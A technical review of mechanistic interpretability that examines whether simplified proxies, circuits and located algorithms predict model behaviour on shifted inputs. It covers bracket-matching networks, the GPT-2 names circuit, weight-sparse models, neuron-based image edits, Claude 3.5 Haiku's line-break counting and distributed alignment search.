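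*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ)

The product *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ is a sum of 32 terms, one for each entry in the lists. The first simplification shortens this sum using *singular value decomposition*, which finds new axes for the vectors and ranks them by how much of the vectors' overall size they account for. The researchers computed these axes from 1,000 training strings and kept only the top few. Keeping four axes reduces the sum to four terms.

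The second simplification, *clustering*, sorts the queries and keys from the same training strings into groups, then replaces each query or key with the centre of the nearest group. With 16 groups, every query becomes one of 16 standard queries, and a researcher can list what the head does for each. A third method, *one-hot attention*, needs no training strings. It leaves the queries and keys unchanged and gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

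The researchers measured how often each proxy and the original predict the same closing bracket, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention patterns. For patterns *P* and *Q* with average *M*, this divergence is ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 bit when no position receives attention in both.

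| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Proxy with four axes | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar order of opening and closing, new bracket types | Perfect | Nearly always the same prediction | Close match |
| New order of opening and closing | Nearly perfect | Often a different prediction | Close match |
| Deeper nesting, up to 20 levels | About 75% | Poorer match than on familiar strings | Slightly more accurate than the original |

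The second row is a smaller distribution shift than it looks. A string of 32 brackets can open and close in about 35 million orders, so almost any fresh string from the training distribution has an order the network has never seen. When Friedman and colleagues tested such strings, the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new orders. The proxy therefore fails on ordinary new data too. Its near-perfect score came from an unusually easy test with no strings longer than 30 brackets. Only the deeper nesting falls outside the training distribution.

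Without looking inside the original model, one could have forecast its behaviour on the new orders better than the four-axis proxy did by assuming it always predicts the correct bracket. This forecast would have been almost perfect, because the original is nearly always correct on those orders. On the deeper strings, the same forecast would be right about three times in four.

### What the simplification drops

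When the four-axis proxy attends to the wrong bracket, that bracket is usually an even number of positions away from the right one. The largest few axes clearly separate odd depths from even ones, and the proxy keeps this distinction. It loses some of the fainter differences, such as the one between depth 3 and depth 5. This loss probably does little harm in short strings, because they have few brackets at depths the proxy could confuse.

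The researchers examined a proxy with eight axes on deeper strings. Its errors were much like the original's at shallow depths, but it did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The original seems to represent these depths partly along directions that hardly matter in shallower strings. The simplification discarded those directions because its axes came from shallow strings.

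One-hot attention errs in the other direction, making the network seem to cope better with greater depth than it does. On deep strings, the original network sometimes gives the most attention to the right bracket but spreads so much over other positions that its final prediction is wrong. One-hot attention removes this spread and so corrects the error. The same simplification was accurate on new orders, so passing one out-of-distribution test doesn't guarantee passing another.

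Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes for the failures of the first two methods. The first is that the axes and clusters come from familiar data, in which case adding deeper strings to the 1,000 examples should help. But that fix is of little use for forecasting, because it requires running the network on the unfamiliar inputs, and anyone who can do that can record its answers. The second cause is that small features can still matter. If so, ranking axes by size would drop important information even if the examples covered every depth.

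### Code in unfamiliar languages

To find out whether the problem was specific to brackets, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They tested these models on other Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. This time they simplified only one of the 16 attention heads at a time. They counted how often the simplified model made the same prediction as the original in cases where the original was right.

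The simplified models matched the original more often in Java than in the unfamiliar languages, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. It was small for spaces and reserved words such as "return", which a model can often guess from nearby characters, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. The worst case came from cutting a single head, apparently an induction head, from 64 axes to 16. This left 75% of predictions for repeated names unchanged in Java but only 61% in an unfamiliar language.

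There was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues think the next bracket can be predicted from the surrounding code, so the model depends less on an exact count. In a separate test with artificial commands such as "turn thrice", they found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations and a small gap when the commands got longer. So simplified proxies don't fail after every shift, but they seem most likely to fail when the model has to pick out one particular earlier item.

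### A circuit that leaves out the mistakes

Circuits are also simplified proxies, but they leave out whole components instead of axes. The best-studied example is the circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass on a signal to avoid that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

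*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on sentences that also repeat Mary's name. The circuit outperformed the full model, even though the repetition it relies on no longer singles out John. Researchers had kept the connection from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition and ablated the connections to those heads from every other word, so the circuit could not detect the second "Mary". The full model uses all the same heads with extra connections, so the circuit, like one-hot attention, left out something that makes the full model perform worse.

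Circuits can also fail when the wording changes in other ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found a separate circuit for each of several versions of a task, such as sentences with two people or three, and tested each circuit on the other versions. For the task with Mary and John, they compared 21 pairs of circuits across three models. Both circuits worked on each other's sentences in 3 pairs, only one did in 14, and neither did in 4. The three models' circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in all 9 comparisons, so whether circuits transfer depends on the task. Rai and colleagues conclude that a model may use different mechanisms for what people regard as one task.

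Even when the wording doesn't change, the circuit fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences, and it chose the wrong one of the two names 884 times. With everything outside the circuit set to average activations, the 26-head circuit made the same choice as the model in 99.5% of the cases the model got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong. Across four circuits found by different methods, including this one, agreement ranged from 97.3% to 99.5% on the model's right answers and from 11.4% to 41.7% on its wrong ones.

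By these figures, the circuit predicts the model's answers slightly less well than always guessing the right name, which requires no access to the model. That guess would match the model on 99.1% of the sentences, while the circuit matches it on about 98.8%, weighted by how common successes and failures are. The standard faithfulness score, which compares average preferences for the right name, was nonetheless high, at 0.956 out of 1. If a shift in the inputs meant that the model got half the sentences wrong, and the circuit's match rates on the model's successes and failures stayed the same, agreement would drop to about 57%.

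Part of the gap could arise because mistakes are close calls, where any small disturbance flips the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong answers that the model gave by similar margins. This narrowed the gap for several circuits that answer science questions, but a gap remained for every circuit they tested on the task with Mary and John. One automatically discovered circuit for completing Python documentation was an exception, matching 69.4% of its model's errors and 65.6% of its successes.

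Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads that would restore the missing mistakes, and added 63 head-and-position combinations to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on its correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. When the researchers replaced that information with what the model computes for "snack", the circuit switched to the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. An explanation of the circuit based only on names gives no reason to expect that "bone" and "snack" could lead to different answers.

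### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the circuit with the better score also does better on new prompts. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how close its output probabilities were to the model's on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the model's answer on 100 new prompts. A *misranking* is a pair in which the circuit with the better score does worse on the new prompts. For one of their four language-model tasks, comparing years, they used a looser test that counted any valid answer.

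They ran four automated discovery methods 30 times on each task. The score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Choosing at random would be wrong about half the time, ignoring ties, so the score is informative. On average, the mistakes lowered agreement by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points.

The method of ablation can matter more than the choice of circuit. For the task with Mary and John, Geng and colleagues compared the published circuit with copies in which they had swapped some connections. When they replaced the signals from outside a circuit with activations from another prompt, the circuit that did worse on new prompts got the better score in 4.4% of pairs, with an average loss of a third of a point, or one answer out of 300. When they used average activations instead, this happened in 33.9% of pairs, and the average loss was 6.6 points. The test on new prompts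 always used activations from other prompts, so some of that increase comes from disagreement between the two ablation methods.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs to the remaining parts, which may then operate in a state that the intact model never enters. To test this, they took 100 persistent misrankings and restored some original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the wrong preference, including on new prompts. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, so the result shows that replaced signals can cause a misranking, but not how often a typical signal does. All the prompts came from the same tasks, so a high score is an imperfect guide even without a distribution shift.

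### Certified circuits

One proposed remedy is to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on which examples the researcher happened to use. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) take any discovery method and a set of examples, delete each example with a fixed probability, and run the method on the rest. They repeat this 1,000 times and keep a component only if the method selects it in nearly every run.

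This yields a mathematical guarantee. Let *p* be the probability of deleting an example and *τ* the share of runs that must agree. With high confidence, no certified decision changes after up to *r* additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*⌋

Their usual settings for images are *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, which make the fraction about 1.17. This rounds down to a single edit. Larger sets of examples can support guarantees of up to 59 edits. The guarantee covers only the list of components, not the circuit's output on a new input, so experiments are needed to test whether certified circuits perform better when the inputs shift.

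Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits still work on unfamiliar inputs and are smaller than uncertified ones. On shifted sentences for the task with Mary and John, the certified circuit at its best needed 49% of the model's connections, and the uncertified one needed 80%. But they measured how often each circuit gives the correct answer, not how often it gives the same answer as the model.

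| Shifted test | Full model correct | Ordinary circuit correct | Certified circuit correct | Minimum disagreement between certified circuit and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names task | 98% | 99% | 100% | 2% |
| Harder names task | 79% | 85% | 91% | 12% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong | 7% | 60% | 94% | 87% |

The last column follows from the accuracies. If the model is right on 79% of prompts and the circuit on 91%, they must give different answers on at least 12%. On all three tests, certification moves the circuit's accuracy further from the model's. The photographs are an extreme case. Each circuit is for one category, such as crocodiles, and the researchers tested it only on pictures from that category, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%.

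Certified circuits may still help find the components that recognise crocodiles across many kinds of picture. But when used to predict the model's behaviour, they have the same fault as the 26-head circuit, because they leave out whatever makes the model fail. Counting agreement on errors separately, as Zhang and colleagues do, would test these circuits better than measuring accuracy.

### What a failed proxy counts against

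Each of these failures is mainly evidence against one way of simplifying. Singular value decomposition keeps only the largest directions, but the bracket network also used small ones. With all 32 axes, the proxy would be the network itself, so the mismatch would disappear. Friedman and colleagues' results therefore don't show that it is wrong to start from a network's parts. A top-down explanation could fail for the same reason, since a direction for honesty, for example, is also a summary fitted to chosen data.

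Defenders of the bottom-up approach still can't dismiss these results entirely, because their argument depends on an accurate account of the weights. The usual evidence that an account is accurate is that it closely matches the network on familiar inputs. Friedman and colleagues found simplified models that did this but were wrong on other inputs. The weights stay the same on unfamiliar inputs, but the part of them that a researcher has described may no longer be the part that determines the network's behaviour.

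A proxy can also fail on inputs where the explanation drawn from it still predicts correctly. Friedman and colleagues' simplified pictures of the bracket network suggested that it matches brackets by depth. This explanation correctly predicts the network's near-perfect accuracy on new orders, where the four-axis proxy made mistakes. But it makes the same predictions as assuming that the network is always right, so it doesn't predict which deep strings the network gets wrong. Predicting those errors requires the details that the proxies left out.

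It is unclear how widely this applies. Friedman and colleagues used networks that were tiny by current standards, and they simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could widen the gaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, lists "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

### Models with few connections

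Researchers who favour bottom-up explanations can reply that the proxies failed because they divided the network up badly, and that a better decomposition would carry over to new inputs. The best evidence for this is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where Gao's team used a circuit from one of their weight-sparse models to predict specific failures.

The model completes Python code and must close a list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the text so far. A later head outputs "]]" if the average exceeds a threshold. In a text of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But in a text of 40 tokens, two opening brackets average only 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly close the nested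 list with "]".

The full model did fail on long nested lists, and its errors tracked the strength of the averaged signal. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on long lists too. The researchers also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average, and they used such a comment to make the model close a flat list with "]]". Someone without the circuit might have guessed that long lists are difficult, but would have had less reason to suspect a stray bracket in a comment. The simplified account predicted these mistakes on unusual inputs because it included the averaging step that causes them.

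The method for extracting these circuits is less reliable than that example suggests. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then extracted circuits using sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Each of these sentences had one male and one female name, so two rules fit the data: use the pronoun for the first name, or use the opposite of the pronoun for the second.

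When both names have the same gender, the rules give different answers. The model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 extraction runs, 77 produced a circuit that passed the test on the original sentences, but many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on the new ones. Although the model had learned the right rule, the sentences used to extract the circuits fit both rules, just as Li and colleagues' bracket strings were ambiguous for their models.

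Drori also found that about 30 components were enough to make the model complete sentences with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a nonsense pattern it never learned. With enough components to choose from, an extraction method can assemble a circuit for a behaviour that the model doesn't have. Drori set ablated activations to zero, whereas Gao's team set them to averages, which Drori says might have given more faithful circuits. Drori attributes the problem to the extraction method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

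Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao's team doesn't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient. Researchers therefore need to decompose ordinary weights to explain the models that people use.

### Splitting up ordinary weights

One obstacle is that a network's weights include connections that do nothing useful. Two components that never interact on normal data can still have a large weight between them, according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research. A researcher who reads the weights may mistake this connection for part of the mechanism, but one who ignores it may mispredict the network's behaviour if an unfamiliar input activates both components at once.

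*Parameter decomposition* tries to separate the weights into pieces that do distinct jobs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* = Σ *u*ᶜ(*v*ᶜ)ᵀ

Each piece *c* responds to one pattern *v*ᶜ in the incoming activations and adds one pattern *u*ᶜ to the output. A small correction makes the sum exact. The researchers train the pieces to meet four conditions:

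1. They add up to the model's actual weights.
2. Only a few of them matter for any given input.
3. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third condition is the strictest. Ordinary ablation removes everything outside the circuit at once. If two of the removed parts cancelled each other out, the circuit can seem complete when it isn't. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination of removals that does the most damage and train the pieces to withstand it. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition recommends the same approach for extracting circuits. They add that circuits extracted from decomposed weights by simple ablation have shown similar problems, so decomposing the weights doesn't remove the need for a stricter test than simple ablation.

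Bushnaq and colleagues argue that breaking a network's weights into pieces should make it easier to predict the model's behaviour on inputs from a different distribution. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools replace part of the network with a new function fitted to its activations, and that function may behave differently from the original on new inputs. Pieces of the actual weights don't have this problem. To demonstrate the approach, the researchers edited the weights by hand and changed, as they intended, how the model predicts emotions.

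Only some of the four conditions extend to new inputs. Because the pieces add up to the weights, running all of them gives the model's own answer on any input. But the finding that only a few pieces matter comes from the inputs that the researchers ran. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, defines this condition for inputs "in the training dataset". After a shift in inputs, a piece that had not mattered may start to matter, as the bracket network's faint directions did at depth 11. A direct test would be to choose the pieces using one kind of text, use only those to predict the model's answers on another kind, and check whether the predictions catch mistakes that an ordinary circuit of the same size would miss.

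## Component studies that predicted specific failures

Gao's team predicted that a stray bracket in a comment would fool their weight-sparse model, but they had built that model to be readable. Other researchers have made similar predictions about ordinary networks by studying individual neurons or attention heads, noticing something odd about what activates them, and building an unusual input to exploit it.

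### Pictures that exploit a neuron

Some of the first examples came from image recognition. In 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* used a map of a classifier's activations to show why adding a baseball to a picture could change the classifier's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Researchers exploited this by adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog, which CLIP then classified as a piggy bank.

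Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found such oddities more systematically. They studied a network that sorts photographs into types of scene, such as "corridor" or "swimming hole". For each of the 512 neurons in one of its last layers, they marked the image regions where the neuron was most active. They then compared these regions with ones that people had labelled with about 1,100 concepts, such as "water" and "blue". A program combined the concepts using AND, OR and NOT, and searched for the formula *L* whose regions best matched the neuron's regions *N*, according to this score:

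IoU = |*N* ∩ *L*| / |*N* ∪ *L*|

The score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. For one neuron, the program returned "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Most of these descriptions fit loosely. Even with formulas of up to ten concepts, the average score was 0.099, meaning that the area where the neuron was active and the area its formula described overlapped in about a tenth of their combined area. The program also doesn't always find the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presented a method that does, and showed that 10–40% of the earlier formulas were not the best available when concepts overlapped. But a loose description can still be enough to fool a network, because a researcher needs only one unexpected thing that activates the neuron.

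The next step is simple arithmetic. The network's score for a scene *c* is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, plus a constant:

*s*ᶜ = Σₙ *w*ᶜₙ *a*ₙ + *b*ᶜ

If a neuron has a large positive weight for a scene, anything that activates the neuron raises that scene's score. One neuron with a large weight for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, so Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor. The network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron, which responded to water that isn't blue, contributed to "swimming hole", so they coloured the water blue, and the answer changed to "grotto".

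Mu and Andreas report chosen examples and give no overall success rate, but they did vary the size and position of some pasted pictures. The igloo was "quite reliable" unless it was too small, but pasting a cradle into a street to get "fire escape" worked less consistently. They also tried their edits on three other networks trained on the same photographs. Blue water caused errors in many of the networks, which suggests that the error comes from the training photographs and that someone could have found it by studying a different network. The igloo didn't have the same effect on the others, so it is the better example of a prediction that depended on looking inside this particular network.

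Mu and Andreas used the same method on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". Given "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows. They changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which might or might not be true, and the network wrongly answered "contradiction". But other researchers had already found that "nobody" was one of the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, so counting words would have suggested the same edit.

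### How often pasted pictures work

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) note that earlier researchers designed such edits by hand, through trial and error. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, they automated this process for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their program generates artificial patches that make the classifier confuse one category with another. It then searches about 265,000 natural pictures for ones that produce similar activations, tests the 300 closest, and keeps the best ten.

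The program found pictures that worked for all nine ImageNet examples that Casper and colleagues knew of from earlier work. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of categories that the classifier tends to confuse. Of the 50,000 pictures it selected, 6.9% produced the intended error at least half the time. For comparison, the researchers pasted in pieces of photographs of the target category, and 10.4% of those succeeded. When they tried to get the classifier to mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one picture in 1,000 worked at least half the time.

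We can't infer from these figures how often Mu and Andreas's edits would work, because the network and the method were different. But the figures show that pasted pictures often fail even after heavy selection, so a few striking examples are weak evidence of the usual success rate. Casper and colleagues also needed no descriptions of neurons, although their program used the classifier's activations.

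### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

Gurnee and colleagues went much further than describing single neurons and traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, a format common in old emails, court rulings and computer code. Suppose the lines in a passage hold at most 50 characters, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the element were tin, the line would reach only 46 characters and the word would fit.

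People can see how much room is left, but a language model receives tokens, which don't come with character counts. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to do four things:

1. Count the characters in the current line.
2. Work out the width of the earlier lines.
3. Compare the two to estimate how much room is left.
4. Check whether the next word fits.

The counting starts with attention heads in the first layer that attend to the previous line break. For the first few tokens of a line, such a head attends only to the break. After that, its attention spreads to recent tokens, so the amount left on the break roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head converts this to characters at about four per token, then adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. Several heads over two layers combine their estimates. Probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count after this stage were typically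 off by about five characters.

To see how the model represents the count, the researchers averaged its activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a curve, or *manifold*, that twists through six dimensions, somewhat like a coiled spring. The position along the curve gives the count. Coiling keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish without making the activations large. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest counts would need enormous activations.

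The model represents the width of the earlier lines on a similar curve, and compares this width with the current character count using attention heads that the researchers call *boundary heads*. As in the bracket network, the attention between two positions depends on how well a query lines up with a key. A boundary head rotates the curves relative to each other, so that the query for a count of *i* lines up best with the key for a width of *i* + *ε*, where *ε* is a small number of characters. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. A single head's output can be similar with 5 characters left and with 17, but other heads use different values of *ε*, and the heads' combined output distinguishes these cases.

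In later layers, the room left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary computed from average activations ranked a place where the line should break above a place where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

They also checked that the model uses these curves. In the passage about aluminum, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters, *μ*₄₂, with the average for another count *c*:

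*a*′ = *a* − *μ*₄₂ + *μ*ᶜ

Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions greatly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

### Strings that disrupt the count

Gurnee and colleagues then examined the counting heads on other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to the string "@@". In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, "@@" separates line numbers from the code that follows, so it can make sense to start counting after it. The researchers predicted that the heads would also attend to "@@" instead of the previous line break in ordinary prose, where "@@" has no such meaning.

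The researchers inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminum and kept the line lengths the same. Before the insertion, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Afterwards, its predicted next token changed, and the attention heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break.

Any odd string might have had this effect, so the researchers also tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break moderately, but the break usually remained the most likely next token. They list seven strings, most of them common in code, that substantially disrupted the line-break prediction, including "@@", ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to reduce the probability of a line break more.

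That correlation is stronger evidence than the result for "@@" alone, because it covers many strings that the researchers hadn't picked out by studying the heads. But it doesn't rule out every other explanation, since a string from code might, for example, make the model expect more code and so change its next token for reasons unrelated to counting. The researchers also tested counting more directly by asking the model which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one of them changed its answer, but if the text after "@@" was longer than the other piece, the model correctly chose the other piece as shorter. We would expect this if the model starts counting at "@@".

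Gurnee and colleagues were able to make this forecast without working out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles documents whose width varies. This is encouraging for the bottom-up approach, since no one has a complete account of a large model. But they predicted only that "@@" would disrupt the count, not by how much. And because they tried different strings in the same passage, they learned how unusual "@@" is among strings, but not how often it would cause an error across many passages.

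The work also took a lot of expert time. The researchers first tried probes and interventions without a map of the model's features, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They did better with a learned dictionary of 10 million features and an *attribution graph*, an automatically traced map of which features influenced a particular output. Even with these tools, they found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on specially constructed text. They had also chosen a skill that the model performs well and that is easy to test, and they recommend choosing such skills because the mechanisms are likely to be clearer. Their success does not establish whether such tracing helps people forecast a model's decisions more generally.

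It isn't known whether "@@" would cause the same failure in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found a similar count in most of the seven open models it examined. The signal was clearest somewhere in layers 3 to 18, depending on the model, rather than in the first two layers as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of line breaks correctly, while models in the GPT-2 family predicted 12.3–19.7%. T-Tech didn't test the disruptive strings or intervene on the count, so its results don't show that the same failure is common.

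### An error rate for repeated names

Another prediction from a circuit does come with an error rate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to name the recipient in sentences where John gives something to Mary. The circuit seems to follow three steps: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. This suggested that the model would struggle if both names occurred twice. To test this, the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the one that introduces the two people and the one in which John gives something away. In the control, the inserted sentence mentioned John instead.

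| Input | Answer from the three-step method | How often GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | Mary | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | Mary | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | No name left | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence didn't cause the errors. Researchers used the circuit to find a real weakness, and because they tested a set of sentences, we know how often the model fails on them. But the three-step method overstates the weakness. It gives the model no basis for choosing Mary, yet the model still preferred the right name more than three quarters of the time.

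The forecast was less accurate when *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* added another mention of Mary, so that passages named her three times and John twice. According to the paper, the method implies that the model suppresses whichever name occurs most often, so it should answer "John". On average the model still favoured "Mary", the right name, though by a smaller margin. The explanation correctly predicted this weaker preference, but not which name the model would choose. Always guessing the right name would have predicted the model's answers more accurately on both kinds of passage.

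### Finding the same inputs without looking inside

A search based only on behaviour could probably have found all of these failures. *Interpretability in the Wild* acknowledges that enough effort would have found the failure with repeated names without knowledge of the circuit. To find the igloo failure, a program could have pasted an example of each of the roughly 1,100 labelled concepts into a picture of a corridor and recorded the network's outputs. Some concepts are colours or whole scenes, which are harder to paste, but even several attempts at each would take a computer little time.

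For line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues' own control was a small search of this kind. Someone who tried their 180 strings in random order would reach one of the seven most disruptive after about 23 attempts on average. They would need to see the probability of a line break, or at least the model's next token, but no activations. They would also need to suspect that short strings could interfere with line breaks, which is much easier once somebody has shown that they can.

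Such a search gets harder as the required input gets longer. A computer could try all 9,025 two-character strings made from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ten-character strings. If only a few of those caused a failure, and the model's output on similar strings showed no sign of it, random testing would almost certainly miss them, but an attention head that responded to part of the string might provide a clue. All the failures described here were easier to find than that.

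Knowing the mechanism can also suggest where else a model might fail. Someone who found "@@" by trial and error would know only that it disrupts line breaks in one passage. Gurnee and colleagues, who knew the mechanism, also had reason to expect trouble when the model compares the lengths of two texts. To measure how much this knowledge helps, researchers could give two teams the same number of attempts to make a model fail on a new task, and explain the mechanism to only one team.

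## Locating a known algorithm in a language model to predict when it will be wrong

Gurnee's team had to discover how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters before they could predict that "@@" would disrupt the count. A researcher can instead start with an algorithm that would solve a task and find where a model carries it out on familiar inputs. The researcher then checks whether the model still carries it out on each unfamiliar input. If it doesn't, its answer is probably wrong. Huang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and got the main positive result for a top-down method.

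### An algorithm for price ranges

In their price-range task, the model receives a prompt such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7." An obvious algorithm makes two checks and answers "yes" if both succeed:

answer = (item > lower bound) AND (item < upper bound)

| Item, for a range of $5 to $10 | Above the lower bound? | Below the upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
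| $7 | true | true | yes |
| $3 | false | true | no |
| $12 | true | false | no |

A model that always answers correctly might not use these two checks. It could instead compare the item's distance from the middle of the range with half the range's width, which gives the same answers. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a complicated network. It treats both as causal models, in which some variables determine others. The algorithm, called the *high-level causal model*, has a few variables, such as the two checks, and the network has a huge number of activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding activations.

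The table shows what such a change should do. If we copy the upper-bound check from the $7 prompt into the $12 prompt, both checks become true and the answer should change to "yes". If we copy it into the $3 prompt, the answer should stay "no", because the item is still below the lower bound. More than one algorithm can pass these tests on the same model, so a pass doesn't prove that the algorithm is the only correct description.

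### Finding the checks inside the model

The model has no activation labelled "below the upper bound", so a researcher has to search for one. Huang and colleagues used *Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS), which looks for a set of directions in the activations that behaves like the variable. It runs the model on two prompts, a *base* and a *source*, and replaces the base's activations *r*ᵇ with

*r*′ = *r*ᵇ + *RR*ᵀ(*r*ˢ − *r*ᵇ)

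Here *r*ˢ is the source's activations, and the columns of *R* are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula replaces the base's values along those directions with the source's and leaves everything else unchanged. For price ranges, one direction per check was enough. If the base's value along that direction is −3 and the source's is 2, the base's value becomes 2.

At first *R* is arbitrary, and the intervention does nothing useful. DAS improves it by training on *N* pairs of prompts. For each pair, the algorithm determines the answer *y*ᵢ that the base should give after the swap, and DAS adjusts *R* to make that answer more probable, without changing the model's weights. It minimises

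ℓ = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | base *i* after the swap)

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) measures how well the search succeeded. If *ŷ*ᵢ is the answer the model gives after the swap, then

IIA = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ]

where 1[ ] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 0.95 means that 95 swaps in 100 had the effect the algorithm predicts.

Huang and colleagues trained DAS on 10,000 pairs of familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. The best location for both checks was the token containing the whole-number part of the item's price, around layers 8 to 10 for the lower bound and 11 to 12 for the upper. This is plausible because the model has read both bounds by the time it reaches the price. When the item fails the lower-bound check, the model seems to answer "no" without checking the upper bound, so even this simple algorithm doesn't exactly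 describe what the model does.

A search that optimises for the right answer after a swap might find a route to it that the model never uses by itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested this possibility by planting extra pathways in language models. These pathways became active only when an intervention pushed the model into an unnatural state. On a task about gender, most of the successful DAS interventions worked through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, successful interventions almost never showed signs of using such a route, so the problem seems uncommon in ordinary models.

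### Two ways to predict an error

*Counterfactual simulation* takes the located variable from a run on a new prompt and transplants it into familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. Suppose the new prompt uses lira signs, the range is ₤5 to ₤10, the item costs ₤12, and the model answers "yes". If the model reached that answer by the algorithm, both checks must be true in its run. We can test them one at a time:

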